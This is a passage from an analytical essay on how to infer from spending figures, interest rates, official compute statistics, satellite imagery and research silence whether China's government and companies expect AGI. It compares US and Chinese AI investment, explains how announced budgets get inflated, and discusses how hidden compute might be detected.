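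The state has mainly supported the slow investments, through the Big Fund and the protection of Chinese suppliers, while companies have rushed to buy or rent chips. This difference is weak evidence that Chinese officials expect AGI late or never and that Chinese companies expect it soon, because both had other reasons for their choices. Companies had customers waiting. For most of this period, China could not buy the best chips at any price, and a government that could get only a few foreign chips would have turned to tools whatever it expected, as with the ceiling in the earlier model.

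The H200 offer is more informative because this time the US government was willing to sell a chip that China could have used immediately. China's limits on buying it are moderate evidence that its leaders did not expect a decisive AGI within about three years.

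## Can company spending stand in for a state's belief?

Restricting the H200 was a government decision, but companies pay for most AI computing in both China and the United States. American companies spend several times as much as Chinese ones. An analyst who concludes from this that the US government believes in AGI and China's doesn't is making two inferences, one from what companies spend to what they believe, and another from what they believe to what their government believes.

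### Counting the spending

The credit-rating agency Moody's projected in August 2026 that the six largest American hyperscalers would spend over $785 billion that year, according to Caixin Global. Moody's figure for China's leading technology companies was about $140 billion, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The American total is about 5.6 times the Chinese one.

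Rhodium Group arrived at almost the same Chinese total, 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which would be 103% more than in 2025. It put American data-centre investment at about $800 billion. The agreement between the two Chinese totals may be partly a coincidence, because they don't seem to cover the same companies. Rhodium's 13 firms include Huawei, three state-owned telecoms operators, two AI laboratories and four independent data-centre companies. ByteDance isn't on the list, yet Rhodium says ByteDance's plan contributed more than any other to this year's growth.

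Other estimates differ more. The investment firm Capital Group expects $791 billion of American spending and $118 billion of Chinese spending, a ratio of 6.7, according to Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. For 2025, Bank of America's analysts thought AI capital spending in China as a whole might reach 700 billion yuan, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Rhodium's growth rate implies only about 460 billion yuan that year for the firms it covers.

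Capital spending also leaves out some of what companies have committed to AI. The six American companies have signed data-centre leases worth about $1.2 trillion, and over $820 billion of that is for leases that have not started. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a common arrangement in which a separate company borrows to build the data centre and the hyperscaler rents it for years. Most of the debt therefore never appears in the hyperscaler's accounts. In China, Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI in the second quarter of 2026. Rhodium found this money in Tencent's operating cash flow, not in its capital spending, which was only slightly larger than the prepayment.

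Forecasts of this spending change quickly too. In January, Moody's expected the same six American companies to invest $500 billion in data centres during 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November 2025, Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast about half of what Moody's and Rhodium now expect from China, although it counted only the top internet companies.

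### Why a spending gap is not a belief gap

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that American data centres had a capacity of 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Chinese ones 28. The ratio is about 1.9, much smaller than the ratio in spending. One reason is that the spending figures cover a single year, while capacity includes everything from earlier years that still works. Many of these data centres are older than ChatGPT and run websites, video and ordinary cloud services.

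But this difference between yearly spending and accumulated capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the IEA expects the two countries to add nearly equal amounts of capacity by 2030. It projects totals of 100 gigawatts for the United States and 67 for China, which are increases of 48 and 39 gigawatts.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2026, Moody's | Over $785 billion | About $140 billion | 5.6 |
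| Capital spending in 2026, Capital Group | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |
| Data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, IEA | 52 GW | 28 GW | 1.9 |
| Capacity added by 2030, IEA forecast | 48 GW | 39 GW | 1.2 |

The IEA's forecast for the United States may be too low. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race* (2026) reports a forecast of 118 gigawatts by 2030, which would raise the last ratio to 1.7. Chinese capacity is even less certain. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States at the end of 2026, and say that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

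Prices explain some of the remaining difference. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre for inference at $25 billion to $30 billion. At that price, $140 billion would buy about 5 gigawatts, but the IEA forecasts that China will add nearly 8 a year. Land and construction are cheaper in China, and local state-owned companies that appear in neither Moody's total nor Rhodium's are also building. At the same price, the Americans' $785 billion would buy 26 to 31 gigawatts, about three times what the IEA expects them to add in a year. Some of their money must be going into new chips for existing buildings, sites that will open later, or things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses.

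A gigawatt also measures electricity, not computing. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds estimate that the United States will have six or seven times as much installed compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. They think the gap could reach twelve times if Washington strictly enforced its controls. An analyst who treated these ratios as measures of belief would conclude that Americans believe in AGI slightly more than the Chinese do, twice as much or twelve times as much, depending on which ratio she chose.

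Chip supply also limits spending. Tencent's capital spending trended lower in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips, according to Rhodium. In the second quarter of 2026, its spending was 176% higher than a year earlier. The directors' belief in AI probably didn't fall and rise with the spending. Nationally, BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, and Rhodium's figures for 2026 imply a ratio of about six. Rhodium attributes the faster Chinese growth partly to better supplies of chips.

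Money is the other limit. Chinese companies can borrow cheaply, but American companies can borrow much more. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a Chinese account of the Rhodium survey, gives a median rate of 2.8% on Tencent's long-term yuan loans in 2025, against an average of about 4.4% on the long-term bonds of five American cloud companies. Those five raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. ByteDance's largest loan, described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026), was less than a fifth of that. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium survey, told The New York Times that limits on finance "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run.

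Chinese and American companies differ little in how much they spend relative to what they can afford. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which is the money left after running their businesses and paying for investments, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. For the five American companies, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. Companies in both countries are spending nearly all the cash they generate, or slightly more. If sacrifice is the best sign of conviction, the Chinese companies look about as convinced as the American ones, though what they are convinced of is not necessarily AGI.

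### What do the companies say they believe?

Brookings finds that Chinese companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, with two exceptions, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Liang says that AGI is DeepSeek's destination, but he also says, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." DeepSeek's budget alone would suggest modest expectations. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing. If DeepSeek spends much more next year, it will most likely be because it has found investors, since Liang has held his views on AGI for years.

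Wu believes in AGI and has the money to pursue it. In February 2025, when Alibaba announced its plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, he told investors that AGI was its main objective. In May 2026 he suggested that spending might exceed the plan, but his reason was commercial. Nearly all the cards in Alibaba's servers were in use, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). Wu also sells computing to other companies and benefits if they believe that AGI is coming, so his budget would make sense whether or not he believes it himself.

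Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is more cautious. He told reporters in September 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably remain far behind them in many others. A year later Zhipu was trying to raise $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Its annualised revenue had grown about twentyfold between January and August, so it had reason to seek the money even if it didn't expect superintelligence.

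ByteDance may be China's biggest spender, but its plans don't suggest it expects a decisive race to end soon. Its co-founder, Zhang Yiming, recently told his AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier, but not before 2029 or 2030, according to unnamed sources in 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026). He also wanted them to think long-term and not rely on distillation.

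ByteDance's spending is also hard to establish, because it is a private company and outsiders depend on leaks. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a 2026 budget of $23 billion, more than half of it for AI processors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On 9 May 2026 Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase partly to the price of memory chips, so some of the extra money would buy no extra computing. Eighteen days later Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) said the company was discussing up to $70 billion.

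The uncertainty about ByteDance's spending changes the national comparison. If Moody's counted ByteDance at $70 billion, using the $30 billion figure instead would cut the Chinese total to $100 billion and raise the American lead from 5.6 times to 7.9 times. Some of the money will also be spent outside China. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland.

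### Could ordinary demand pay for the data centres?

One way to test whether companies are betting on AGI is to work out how much their data centres must earn to pay for themselves. If ordinary customers could never provide that much revenue, the companies may be counting on something extraordinary. Suppose a company invests K, its equipment lasts T years, its investors want a yearly return of r, and a share m of its revenue is left after running costs. It then needs a yearly revenue of

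R = (K / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T).

If equipment lasts five years, the return is 10% and running costs use up half the revenue, each dollar invested has to bring in about 53 cents of revenue a year. China's $139 billion for 2026 would therefore need to earn about $73 billion a year until 2031. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of Chinese AI models at only $10.7 billion. This measure scales current subscriptions and usage fees up to a full year. The figure covers seven developers between March and August, with ByteDance earning about $4 billion and Alibaba $2.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

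The required revenue is therefore nearly seven times what Chinese models earn now. On the same assumptions, America's $785 billion in spending would require about $414 billion in revenue a year. Rhodium puts OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion, so that is about four times the combined revenue of these two companies alone. By this test, Chinese companies are betting more heavily on future demand than American ones, although comparing total spending suggests the opposite.

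China's AI revenue could plausibly catch up. It would have to grow about 90% a year to go from $10.7 billion to $73 billion in three years, and people in China already use far more AI than they pay for. According to 虎嗅网, the country's models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has over 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan a day. A standard task usually costs 4 to 50 cents on a leading Chinese model and $2 to $4 on the best version of Anthropic's Claude. Chinese companies began raising prices in 2026, and if customers accept the increases, revenue could rise a lot without better models.

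Some of the returns appear outside model revenue. Tencent's advertising revenue rose by 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company credited its AI. If AI caused all of that growth, it added about $4.7 billion a year in revenue, equal to 44% of the $10.7 billion. Cloud companies also earn money by renting computing to customers who run their own models.

However, Rhodium expects another $193 billion of Chinese investment in 2027, which would add about $102 billion a year to the $73 billion target. Growth would then have to be about 150% a year for three years. That is hard to believe in a market where, according to Goldman Sachs, people and companies rarely pay for software.

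Even if the investment never pays off, the companies may not be betting on AGI. They may be too optimistic about chatbots, or they may be protecting their existing business, since Alibaba could lose cloud customers if it stopped building while Tencent continued. An analyst might estimate that 80% of boards that expected AGI would invest more than current demand justifies, and that 60% of other boards would do so during a boom. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.3, and it would apply to the board's belief, not the government's.

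### Reading AGI from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a related test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), but they looked at the bond market instead of companies. (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what traders know.) People who expect AGI to make them much richer have less reason to save now. People who expect it to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either way, lenders would want higher real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a simple version,

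r = ρ + γg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people came to expect growth of 10%, it would rise to 11%. An extinction risk of 8% a year would have the same effect, so a high rate couldn't tell an analyst which of the two people expected. Long-term rates in early 2023 were low, and Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind within 30 years.

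The test has an advantage over counting data centres, because traders could make a lot of money by being right about AGI before others were. But it depends on γ, a guess about how much less a dollar would be worth in a world that AGI had made rich, which is the problem of state-dependent utility again. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because workers who expected AGI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Rates might also rise because governments are running deficits or hyperscalers are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres.

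Bond prices are even weaker evidence of a state's beliefs, because they reflect traders' expectations. They are particularly hard to use as evidence in China, where the state owns the largest banks and limits how much money can leave. Tencent's cheap loans are not a sign that Chinese lenders doubt AGI, because weak growth and low inflation would keep rates low anyway.

### Does the state steer, permit or host the spending?

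A government can host data centres that companies would have built anyway, permit spending that it has the power to stop, or steer companies towards spending that they would not have chosen. Only steering provides much evidence of what the government wants.

Beijing clearly steers companies' choice of chips. Feng reports that ByteDance has given Chinese chips a larger share of its budget to reduce political risks and follow the government's wishes. In December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their planned 2027 spending from Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. New American controls had just made foreign supply less reliable, so the companies might have done this without pressure from Beijing.

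There is much less evidence that Beijing decides how much private companies spend in total. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the company's new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Another executive, James Mitchell, expected Tencent's cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably decline. They sounded like managers reassuring shareholders rather than carrying out a national plan. Beijing can more easily direct the state-owned telecoms operators, but they account for only part of Rhodium's total.

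The state's own investments are better evidence of its priorities than company spending is. According to 虎嗅网, government funds and investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, most of them state-owned, have provided another 14%. The government's share is about 30% in AI cloud computing. Most of the money for models and applications has come from private investors, so the people in China who talk most about building AGI have had to raise most of their funding outside the state. Rhodium expects even a more aggressive state programme to concentrate on chips rather than frontier laboratories.

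This looks more like a policy of self-reliance than a bet on AGI, but there are other explanations. Banks like to lend against servers because they can seize and sell them, unlike a researcher's ideas. The laboratories also may not need the state's money. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as much as in the whole of 2025. A government that wanted AGI could reasonably leave them to private investors and spend its own money on the chips they lack. And if DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, as Graylin and colleagues say, this division of spending may already be changing. An analyst might think that 50% of leaderships that expected AGI within ten years would have divided their money like this, compared with 70% of other leaderships. Her probability that China's leaders expect AGI within ten years would then fall from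 20% to about 15%.

In the United States, private money dominates even more. Lee cites Brookings data showing about $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts, less than 1% of the $785 billion that the six hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Local governments don't always welcome the data centres. In *Backlash vs boom*, Chen (2026) contrasts American communities that resist them with Chinese towns and counties that compete for them. If company spending revealed a state's beliefs, the $785 billion would imply that the US government believes in AGI more strongly than any other government, even if nobody in it had ever thought about AGI.

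## How far can a state exaggerate or hide its AI spending?

Outsiders could not determine ByteDance's 2026 budget to within a factor of two, even though the company had no obvious reason to mislead them. A government might well have reasons to do so. Its officials may want to exaggerate spending to impress rivals and investors, or hide it to avoid alarming Washington. Exaggerating is much easier than hiding, and foreign journalists sometimes inflate the figures themselves.

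### How a forecast turned into a budget

On 6 January 2025, three Chinese agencies issued guidelines for a national data infrastructure. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reports that Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said at the press conference that the infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years. Xinhua attributed the figure to a preliminary industry estimate, so it was a forecast rather than a budget. The investment was also not mainly for AI. CSET, which translated the guidelines, describes a plan to make most of China's public data, and some corporate and personal data, searchable in a single catalogue by 2029.

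Seventeen months later the same sum appeared again in a plan for AI data centres. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported on 9 June that China was "preparing to spend" about 2 trillion yuan over five years. Its unnamed sources said that agencies were still drafting the plan and that state firms such as China Mobile would run most of the centres. On 8 July Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that China "is allocating" the money, though there was no sign that Beijing had approved the plan.

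The day after Bloomberg's story, Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traced the figure to the 2025 press conference. It called the sum "peanuts" because it comes to about $60 billion a year, while American hyperscalers were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026. The comparison is rough, since the American companies also build abroad, but it corrects for headlines that make five years of spending look like one year's.

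Trivium is probably right about where the number came from, but officials may have reused it in drafting a new plan. The 2025 forecast covered networks, security and data systems as well as computing. The 2026 draft covers data centres, relies heavily on government debt and reserves at least 80% of core technology for Chinese suppliers. If investment had kept pace with the forecast, nearly 570 billion yuan of the original 2 trillion would already have been spent by the time Bloomberg's story appeared.

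Repeated reports of the same programme can mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose she gives a 20% probability that China's leaders expect AGI within ten years, and treats a 2 trillion yuan programme as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Her probability should rise to 23%. If she counts the press conference, Bloomberg's story and Fortune's story as three separate pieces of evidence, each with that ratio, it rises to 30%.

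Adding the figures together is just as risky. The 2 trillion yuan, the planning agency's 4 trillion for computing networks and the industry ministry's 3.8 trillion for information infrastructure come to 9.8 trillion, but a single data centre in Inner Mongolia could be counted in all three.

### One bank's trillion yuan

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan over five years, which ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* similarly presented as a national allocation. The money was to reach AI companies as equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, according to ChinaTalk. Borrowers have to repay loans, so the state gives up much less than the headline amount. If the bank lent the whole trillion for five years at one percentage point below the market rate, it would forgo 50 billion yuan in interest, or 5% of the headline amount, and bear any losses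 from bad debts.

Some of the trillion yuan was probably business that the bank already had. Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance* reports over 400 billion yuan in outstanding credit to companies in the AI industry at the end of June, apparently in 2025, and about 82 billion in other services. If all this were new business, the bank would have met 48% of a five-year pledge in under six months, so many of the loans were probably older than the pledge.

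The pledge is also modest for a bank of this size. Bank of China's yuan lending grew by 1.84 trillion yuan in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The pledge, at 200 billion yuan a year, equals 11% of that growth. On a results call, the bank's managers said they served 5,200 "core AI companies". Divided equally among them, the trillion yuan pledged would come to about 190 million yuan ($27 million) each.

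In May 2026 the bank promised another trillion yuan over five years, this time for biomedicine, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). The bank's directors presumably don't expect a decisive race in biomedicine. The bank seems to offer a trillion yuan to industries that Beijing has named as priorities, so its AI pledge is very weak evidence of a belief in AGI.

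Local branches also make their own announcements. GMT8 Press' *The Bank of China announced the "Action Plan to Support the Development* (2025) describes a five-year plan by the Guangxi branch to provide 30 billion yuan for AI. This money is probably part of the national trillion yuan, so adding the two figures is likely to count it twice.

### Money announced, raised and invested

China's guidance funds, which are state investment funds meant to attract outside capital, have fallen short of their fundraising targets. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) cites figures from Zero2IPO, a Chinese market research firm, showing that in early 2020 the 1,741 funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. The target covered every industry the state favoured, not only AI, and some of the newer funds were presumably still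 raising money.

A government sponsor typically puts in 20% to 30% of a fund's money and hopes that "social capital" will supply the rest. China's National Audit Office examined 235 funds in 2016 and found that only 15% had raised any social capital. In 2018 it checked a sample of provincial venture funds and found that one in six had never made an outside investment. Some local governments had set up AI funds in places with hardly any AI companies to invest in.

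"Social capital" often comes from other parts of the state. In four Shandong funds, the government and provincial state firms supplied over 80% of the money. The first round of the semiconductor Big Fund raised nothing from private investors, and the state tobacco company put in 14%. Some funds also invest in other guidance funds, so the same money can be counted in both a province's total and a city's.

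*The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, a 2023 article by Wei, Ang and Jia, counts over 1,800 funds by 2021, with a combined target of $1.52 trillion. Its abstract also reports that the capital raised fell well short of the target. If the new $138 billion national guidance fund did no better than the 2020 average, it would raise about $60 billion. The new fund may do better, because national funds are usually larger and better connected than local ones.

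Five questions expose most of these exaggerations.

| Question | 2 trillion yuan plan | Bank of China pledge | Guidance funds in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it new? | The sum dates from January 2025 | Probably only in part | No, a running total |
| Is it a budget? | No, a forecast and then a draft | No, a bank's promise | No, a fundraising target |
| Whose money is it? | Government debt and state firms, in the draft | A state-owned bank's, mostly to be repaid | Mixed, but often the state's on both sides |
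| Over how many years? | Five | Five | No common period |
| Has anyone spent it? | Unknown | Partly | They had raised 43% and invested less |

Research budgets are harder to inflate because a ministry's accounts record them, but foreign observers have still overstated them. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* quotes a speaker at an American Air Force event who put Chinese AI spending at $12 billion and expected at least $70 billion by 2020. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, checked such claims for CSET. They concluded that China's public spending on AI research was a few billion dollars in 2018, and were more confident that it was not tens of billions.

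China's budget had no line for AI research, so CSET researchers combined the finance ministry's research totals with data from two large grant programmes, according to CSET's Chinese summary. Such an estimate could be wrong if AI's share of the grants differs from its share of all research. In a hypothetical case where the ministry spends 500 billion yuan on research and 2% of a programme's grants go to AI, an analyst would infer 10 billion yuan of AI research, but if the true share is 6%, the correct figure is 30 billion. Military research was even harder to estimate. The researchers asked readers to draw only "rough orders of magnitude" from their figures, according to The Next Web (2019).

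Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) repeated the exercise with newer budgets and reached a similar result. It estimated, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI-related research, roughly what Washington spends on civilian AI research. It also estimated that guidance funds put about $16 billion a year into companies with some connection to AI, compared with CSET's guess of a few billion at most. A broader definition of an AI company could explain much of that increase. Neither research estimate includes the data centres that state telecoms firms build, so a government could be preparing for AGI on a large scale without this appearing in its research budget.

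### What an EFLOPS total counts

China's official capacity figures are in EFLOPS, not yuan, which makes them look like physical measurements. Officials produce them by adding up the maximum number of calculations each machine could perform per second. That maximum depends on the precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. The table below uses Nvidia's specifications for the H200 and the 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity that China reported for June 2026.

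| Precision | Speed of 10,000 H200s | H200s needed for 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.67 EFLOPS | 33 million |
| 16-bit | 9.9 EFLOPS | 2.2 million |
| 8-bit | 19.8 EFLOPS | 1.1 million |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 39.6 EFLOPS | 0.55 million |

Neither TechNode nor China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives the numerical precision behind the 2,185 figure. Officials are not using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because the figure would then equal about 33 million H200s, far more than China can have. The other rows still allow anything from about half a million H200s to over 2 million.

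Another Chinese agency does state the precision of the computing it counts. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) puts China's total computing capacity at the end of 2024 at 280 EFLOPS at 32 bits. Six months later the country had about 790 EFLOPS of AI capacity alone, nearly three times the earlier total for all computing. Most of that increase must come from a change of units, even though construction was fast.

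A change of units could also look like growth. If officials had switched from counting at 16-bit precision to 8-bit during the year to June 2026, the real increase would have been only 38%, not the reported 177%. Nobody has shown that they did, but readers can't rule it out because the precision isn't stated. The 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS doesn't state a precision either, so an official who was about to miss it could count at a lower one.

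A state's reported computing power also depends on which machines officials include. For 2022, China's industry ministry reported 180 EFLOPS in working data centres. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, counted all the country's computing equipment and put the total at 302 EFLOPS, about two-thirds more.

Even a precise and complete total would overstate usable compute. Chips seldom run at top speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, its chips achieved 38% to 43% of their theoretical speed. If 36.8% of China's AI capacity is in use, as one Chinese estimate suggests, and those chips reach 40% of top speed, the 2,185 EFLOPS would amount to about 320 EFLOPS in practice.

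A total in EFLOPS can instead understate how much capacity a state has for running chatbots. At 16 bits an H20 counts for only 15% of an H200, but its memory is 83% as fast, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can answer users. The academy's chief engineer, He Baohong, told a conference in September that policy was shifting its focus from building capacity to whether anyone could schedule and use it, which suggests that Chinese officials know the limits of their statistic.

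### What outsiders can see

In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many American politicians believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. According to Recorded Future, satellite photographs gave Washington reliable figures by 1961, which showed that the United States was ahead. In 1967 President Johnson admitted, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor."

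A large AI project leaves more traces than a missile does because it needs so much power. If each accelerator uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, then

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW,

which is enough to need its own substation and high-voltage lines. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs rows of fans, chillers or cooling towers. They are usually outdoors, where a satellite can photograph them.

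Epoch AI, an American research group, tracks large data centres using satellite images. Its researchers count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove and work back to the power that the chips could use. They check the result against building permits and company statements. When Epoch published its database of American sites in November 2025, it estimated that those sites held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

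Photographs can also show when the paperwork is wrong. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI applied for permits for 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, hired an aircraft and counted 35. A thermal camera later showed that 33 of them were hot.

Chinese investment approvals, tenders and company filings have been more useful for finding projects than for measuring them. Bloomberg searched these documents in 2025 and found 39 planned data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Their developers wanted more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American law barred them from buying. American officials told Bloomberg they thought there were only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in the whole country. A permit is good evidence of what a developer wanted officials to approve, but much weaker evidence that the chips arrived.

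Procurement notices can reveal even military spending. The South China Morning Post reported that CSET researchers read more than 18,300 published contracts from the Chinese armed forces and concluded that China's military might be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Those published contracts presumably did not include secret ones. Job advertisements have a similar bias, since a laboratory that wants to stay hidden can recruit through its professors.

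### Hiding the purpose instead of the building

A government could hide a cluster of 100,000 accelerators more easily among other data centres than in a cave. China Mobile alone has contracts for AI data centres with a total capacity of over 7 gigawatts, according to China Daily, so a cluster of that size, drawing 140 megawatts, would be about 2% of one company's portfolio. Even clear photographs of the building might not show a foreign analyst whether the chips inside were training models for a national AGI project or answering routine queries from the public.

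A state could hide the project better by splitting it across several sites. China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators in June 2026, and ten more would hardly stand out. But training one model across distant sites is hard, so dispersal better suits a government that wants to run many experiments, or many copies of a finished model, than one that wants a single enormous training run.

Shell companies can conceal who owns the chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had handled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and whose workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that apparently didn't exist. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A state can also hide its computing by renting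 it abroad, because satellite images can reveal a data centre in Malaysia but not who is renting it.

In principle, an analyst could estimate how many chips China is hiding by adding up all those it had made, imported and smuggled, then subtracting the ones whose location she knew. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium. The method works only if the errors are smaller than the number of hidden chips. Estimates of how many Ascend processors China could make in 2027 range from 1.2 million to 6 million, a difference large enough to fill 48 clusters of 100,000 processors each.

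The state can also stop publishing data. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that research by CSET and other American think tanks had prompted Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese databases. Analysts' use of procurement notices had thus helped to close off that source. In 2025 the newspaper found that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of economic statistics, on subjects ranging from land sales to cremations. Most had nothing to do with AI, so if a computing statistic disappeared, an analyst could not assume that AGI was the reason.

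People often reveal what their institutions would prefer to hide. China stopped submitting its fastest supercomputers to the international Top500 ranking, and by 2021 specialists believed it had at least two machines faster than any on the list. But the Chinese scientists who used one of them, a new Sunway machine, wanted credit for their work. They described their calculations in a research paper and won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award.

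### The missing physics papers

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without outside cause, and he wanted to see how foreign colleagues had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant they were working on a bomb.

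Flerov was right, and his reasoning was good because the silence was so unusual. Fission had been a major subject in physics in 1939, and the physicists who had filled the journals with papers on it all stopped publishing at about the same time. Suppose Flerov had started with a 30% probability that the Americans had a secret programme. If such a programme would produce this silence 80% of the time, and physicists without one would fall silent only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 8 and his probability rises to 77%.

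But the war could also explain the silence, since many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. If that raised the chance of silence without a bomb project to 30%, the ratio would fall to 2.7 and his probability would rise only to 53%. Stalin's government didn't need this argument, because its spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since 1941.

The silence was also better evidence of what American physicists feared than of what their government believed. The physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, more than a year before Roosevelt backed a serious effort to find out whether a bomb was possible. A Soviet reader who noticed the missing papers immediately and inferred that the United States was building a bomb would have been wrong at the time.

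Flerov's method depends on a change in how openly researchers share their work. The Chinese armed forces have never published much about their most sensitive research, so their silence about AGI has a likelihood ratio close to 1. DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of how it trains its models. If it and several other Chinese laboratories stopped publishing in the same month, and their best researchers also disappeared from conferences, that would be worth noticing, though commercial secrecy would be a strong rival explanation. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety, and no government had told it to.

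Finding no sign of a secret project is stronger evidence against a large project than a small one. An analyst might start with a 10% probability that China has a secret cluster of a million accelerators reserved for AGI. The cluster would need 1.4 gigawatts and a large part of the country's best chips, so she might give it only a 20% chance of escaping notice. If a search finds nothing, her probability should fall to about 2%. A secret team with 10,000 accelerators would need only 14 megawatts and might escape notice 95% of the time. If she also started at 10% for this team, a search that found nothing should lower her probability only to about 9.5%.

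### The machine in Shenzhen

China has kept at least one large technology project mostly secret. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the type that prints the most advanced chips. ASML, the only company that sells these machines, has never been allowed to ship one to China. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

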